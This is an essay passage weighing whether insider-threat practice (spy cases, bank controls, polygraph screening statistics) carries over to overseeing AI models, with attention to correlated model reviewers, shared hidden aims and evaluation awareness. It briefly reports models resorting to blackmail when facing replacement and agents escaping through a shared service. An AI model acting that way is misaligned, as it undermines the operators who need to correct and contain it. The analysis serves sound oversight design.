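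After the arrest of two KGB officers who had been secretly working for the FBI, a task force tried to find out who had betrayed them. The FBI's records were too poor to show which employees had known about the two men, so the task force investigated nobody and reported in 1987 that there was no evidence of a Soviet spy in the FBI. Ames and Hanssen had each betrayed both officers. In the 1990s the FBI spent years pursuing an innocent CIA officer for spying that Hanssen had done.

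These agencies were better prepared for disloyal staff than almost any other organization, yet two of their employees did enormous harm, one for nine years and the other for more than twenty. These disasters are evidence against a generous reading of the second premise. They cannot be used to estimate how often insider controls fail, because nobody can count the people who considered spying and decided against it.

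### Warning signs, guards and second keys

Bunn and Sagan looked for patterns in a wider range of cases, including bank robberies, assassinations by bodyguards and thefts of nuclear material, so that nuclear site managers could learn from other people's mistakes. Because they deliberately chose failures, their examples can't establish a failure rate either, but they are useful for finding out what each control depends on.

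In 2004, robbers took £26 million from the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, whose vault opened only if two managers worked together. The robbers held both managers' families hostage. (Prosecutors later accused one manager of taking part willingly, but a court acquitted him.) Division of duties protected the bank against one dishonest manager, but not against something that affected both at once.

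Groups of insiders who chose to cooperate committed about 10% of the crimes in one database of thefts and attacks, yet none of the nuclear security experts surveyed by Bunn and a colleague rated such a conspiracy as a highly credible threat. Guards were responsible for 41% of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites in the same database, so adding guards adds protection only if most of them are honest.

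Mechanisms can also fail if the staff know how they are routinely operated. At a Russian nuclear institute that Bunn visited, anyone leaving the vault had to pass two radiation detectors, one American and one Russian. On Thursdays, work in the next building set off the more sensitive American detector, so the staff switched it off, and every insider knew that a theft was less likely to be detected that day.

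Evaluation awareness is a problem for tests of people as well as tests of models. In 2004, the US Energy Department's inspector general found that guards at the Y-12 nuclear weapons site in Tennessee had known up to three weeks ahead which buildings a mock attack would target. For years, their employer had received "outstanding" ratings and a total of $2.2 million in bonuses. Bunn and Sagan conclude that a test the staff know about does not really test the system, but they admit that a fully realistic test could put people in danger.

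CERT's research found warning signs that usually preceded insider sabotage, but those signs are a poor basis for accusing anyone. Bunn and Sagan cite a 2008 study by Moore, Cappelli and Trzeciak of people who had sabotaged their employers' computer systems. Supervisors or coworkers had noticed worrying behavior beforehand in 97% of cases, and 92% of the attacks followed a bad experience at work, such as a dismissal or demotion. But the study covered only people who went on to commit sabotage. Suppose that an organization has 10,000 employees, that one is a saboteur, and that 5% of the rest also behave worryingly at some point. It would then have to find the saboteur among about 500 innocent people with similar records. The figures are still a good reason to treat employees decently and follow up complaints.

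*Seven Science-Based Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats* reviews 35 years of research and finds that organizations have become better at understanding and reducing some kinds of insider threat, but that significant gaps remain. It recommends paying more attention to human factors and social science rather than relying on technology alone. That is sensible advice for an employer, but it also means that much of the field's knowledge is about human beings.

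### Ten spies among ten thousand employees

The polygraph is the nearest thing in personnel security to inspecting a mind. It measures heart rate and other bodily responses while someone answers questions, and an examiner infers from them whether the person is lying. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) calculated what would happen if a government agency used the polygraph to screen 10,000 employees, 10 of whom were spies.

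The calculation assumes an accuracy index of 0.90, which means that a randomly chosen spy would look more deceptive than a randomly chosen loyal employee 90% of the time. The council thought this was better than real screening could achieve. The agency still has to decide how deceptive a response must look before the employee fails:

| | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Spies as a share of all who fail |
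|---|---|---|---|
| **Sensitive setting** | 8 of 10 | 1,598 of 9,990 | 8 / 1,606 ≈ 0.5% |
| **Strict setting** | 2 of 10 | 39 of 9,990 | 2 / 41 ≈ 4.9% |

On the sensitive setting, the test catches most of the spies, but about 200 people fail for every spy caught. On the strict setting, it classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly but misses eight of the ten spies. A test that passed everyone would classify 99.9% correctly.

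Because spies are so rare, most employees who fail the test are loyal. The sensitive setting wrongly fails 16% of the 9,990 loyal employees, or about 1,600 people, and correctly fails 80% of the 10 spies, or 8 people. Ames's examiner had the same difficulty. If many loyal officers react to questions about recruitment and can reasonably explain why, an examiner has little reason to treat a spy's similar explanation differently.

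Doctors also screen for rare diseases with imperfect tests, but they usually have a better test for those who come up positive. The National Research Council found no such follow-up for the polygraph. If the agency gave a second test, just as accurate and entirely independent of the first, to the 1,606 people who failed, about 6 spies and 256 loyal employees would fail again. Only about one in 40 of them would be a spy. The council thought combining different tests should help in principle, but it found no serious research on the idea.

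It therefore advised against relying on the polygraph to screen employees, though it accepted that the test probably deters some people and prompts others to confess. These effects depend on what people believe about the polygraph rather than on its accuracy, and Ames's remark about the test he had not expected is consistent with this. The Energy Department later cut its own screening program from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

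The second premise of the argument from precedent is therefore only partly true. Organizations operate with staff whose intentions they cannot inspect, but they have no reliable way to identify the disloyal ones. They depend on disloyal staff being few and on other controls to limit what each can do.

### Where models differ from employees

The third premise, that a model at work is enough like an employee, runs into trouble first with division of duties. Copies of a model have the same weights, so a message that misleads the copy preparing a payment will probably mislead the copy reviewing it. Let *p* be the chance that one reviewer wrongly approves a bad payment, and let ρ be the correlation between two reviewers' mistakes. The chance that both approve it is

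*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*).

If *p* is 1% and the mistakes are independent (ρ = 0), both reviewers approve one bad payment in 10,000. If ρ is 0.5, they approve about one in 200. If they always make the same mistakes (ρ = 1), they approve one in 100, and the second reviewer adds nothing. Using models from different developers should lower ρ, but those models may have learned from much of the same text and share some weaknesses. The Northern Bank robbery showed that human reviewers are not fully independent either, but the robbers had to find and threaten each family separately.

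An unintended aim would be worse than a shared mistake. Only 10 of the bank's 10,000 employees were thieves, but if training has given a model a hidden aim, all 10,000 copies have it, and any two the bank picks will share it. Copies may still act differently if they receive different instructions, so the bank might get some benefit from telling one to look for the other's errors, but it could not count on the odds of both being dishonest being one in a million.

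Models also work fast and in large numbers. If a person needs two minutes to check a payment, they can check 240 in an eight-hour day. A thousand copies of a model, each preparing one payment a minute, would produce 480,000 in that time, enough to occupy 2,000 reviewers. The bank can use a simple program to limit the number of payments per hour, but it would then give up much of the speed for which it bought the model. Human insiders work more slowly but can also do sudden damage. Ames gave the KGB his list of CIA and FBI sources on a single day in June 1985, and the CIA needed months to work out what was happening.

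Punishment is harder to transfer to models. A model has no salary, family or liberty to lose, and nobody has shown that the prospect of retraining or shutdown deters one. That prospect might have the opposite effect, since models in Anthropic's simulated office often turned to blackmail when they faced replacement. The law can still punish the person or company that runs the model. This gives the operator a reason to log every action under the name of someone responsible, as Multics did, but it influences the model only through the precautions the operator takes.

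An investigator vetting a job applicant can look at twenty or thirty years in which the applicant handled money, kept or broke promises, and mostly did not know that anyone would ever check. A model's record before release comes largely from training and tests, and it becomes less relevant whenever the developer retrains the model. Investigators also know a good deal about what tempts people, such as debt, resentment or flattery, but there is no comparably tested list for models.

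This last difference would matter more if human vetting had a better record. The FBI's background investigation gave no indication that Hanssen would become a spy, and the CIA had known Ames for over two decades.

### What an operator can do with a model

A model's operator has some advantages over an agency investigating a person. An operator who has kept the weights and the full input can rerun the model from the same point as often as necessary, changing one thing at a time. If an email agent has sent a customer list to a stranger, an investigator can delete the stranger's message from the input, repeat the run and see whether the agent still sends the list. This helps to distinguish an attack from an error or an unintended aim, which is very difficult with a person. The CIA could not return Ames to April 1985 to see what he would have done if someone had told him about the coming polygraph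 test. But a rerun may not reproduce the model's original behavior if the model detects that it is being investigated.

The operator can also record everything a model reads and writes. Few people would accept a job on those terms, and even those who did would be unmonitored at home. Hanssen counted his payments from the Russians while on duty, but he kept the cash in a gym bag in his bedroom closet. A model has no time off in which to meet a handler, and its operator can cut off all its contact with outsiders. Companies do not always manage this in practice. In the July break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents found a way out through a service they shared. Logs also help only if someone examines them, and the FBI already had a system that could have recorded Hanssen's searches.

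An agency can dismiss a disloyal officer but cannot correct him, whereas an operator can also retrain a model. The operator still needs evidence that the correction holds in new situations.

The greatest advantage may be that false alarms do much less harm. In the polygraph calculation, the sensitive setting is unacceptable mainly because 1,598 loyal people fail. The National Research Council warned that agencies would lose skilled staff and face credible complaints about civil liberties. A company that wrongly stops 1,598 of a model's 9,990 harmless tasks loses time and annoys some customers, but it doesn't ruin anybody's career. It can therefore use a sensitive detector where an agency could not, at least for actions that can wait. It can send the stopped tasks to a person or a different system and take its time examining each one. The eight harmful tasks the detector caught would still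 be hard to recognize among the false alarms, and the two it missed would go ahead.

### Opaque subjects and sound reviewers

The conclusion of the argument from precedent is true, but Saltzer and Schroeder never denied it, as their borrowed sorting program shows. The bank's vault follows the same pattern. Its rule is that two named managers must be present, and its lock works the same way whatever they are thinking. Nobody needs to inspect a manager's mind to know that one cannot open the vault alone. Where Ames and Hanssen did the most harm, such mechanisms were missing or nobody used them, so one man could read the files, copy them and take them out of the building.

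The precedent relies on human judgment that nobody has written down as a formula, which the 1975 principles leave out. Banks trust the colleague who releases the clerk's payments to judge whether each one looks right. An engineer who reviews a coding agent's payment program makes the same kind of judgment, as does an editor who checks a model's answer for dangerous advice. Organizations can therefore get some protection even where no formal rule exists, by giving the decision to reviewers who are mostly honest and competent and who make different mistakes.

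A company that uses people to review its models can meet that condition about as well as a bank does, as long as it does not give them more work than they can review. If it uses models as reviewers, it first needs evidence that those reviewers are sound, which is the same evidence it lacked for the models they review. Adding more copies of the reviewing model does not provide that evidence. Adding a different model, a conventional program that checks what it can, and people who check a random sample of approved work would make it less likely that one fault gets past every reviewer.

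Insider-threat practice gives a company no precedent for relying on a model's trained restraint alone. Banks take care to hire honest clerks, but they still do not give one clerk the only key to the vault.
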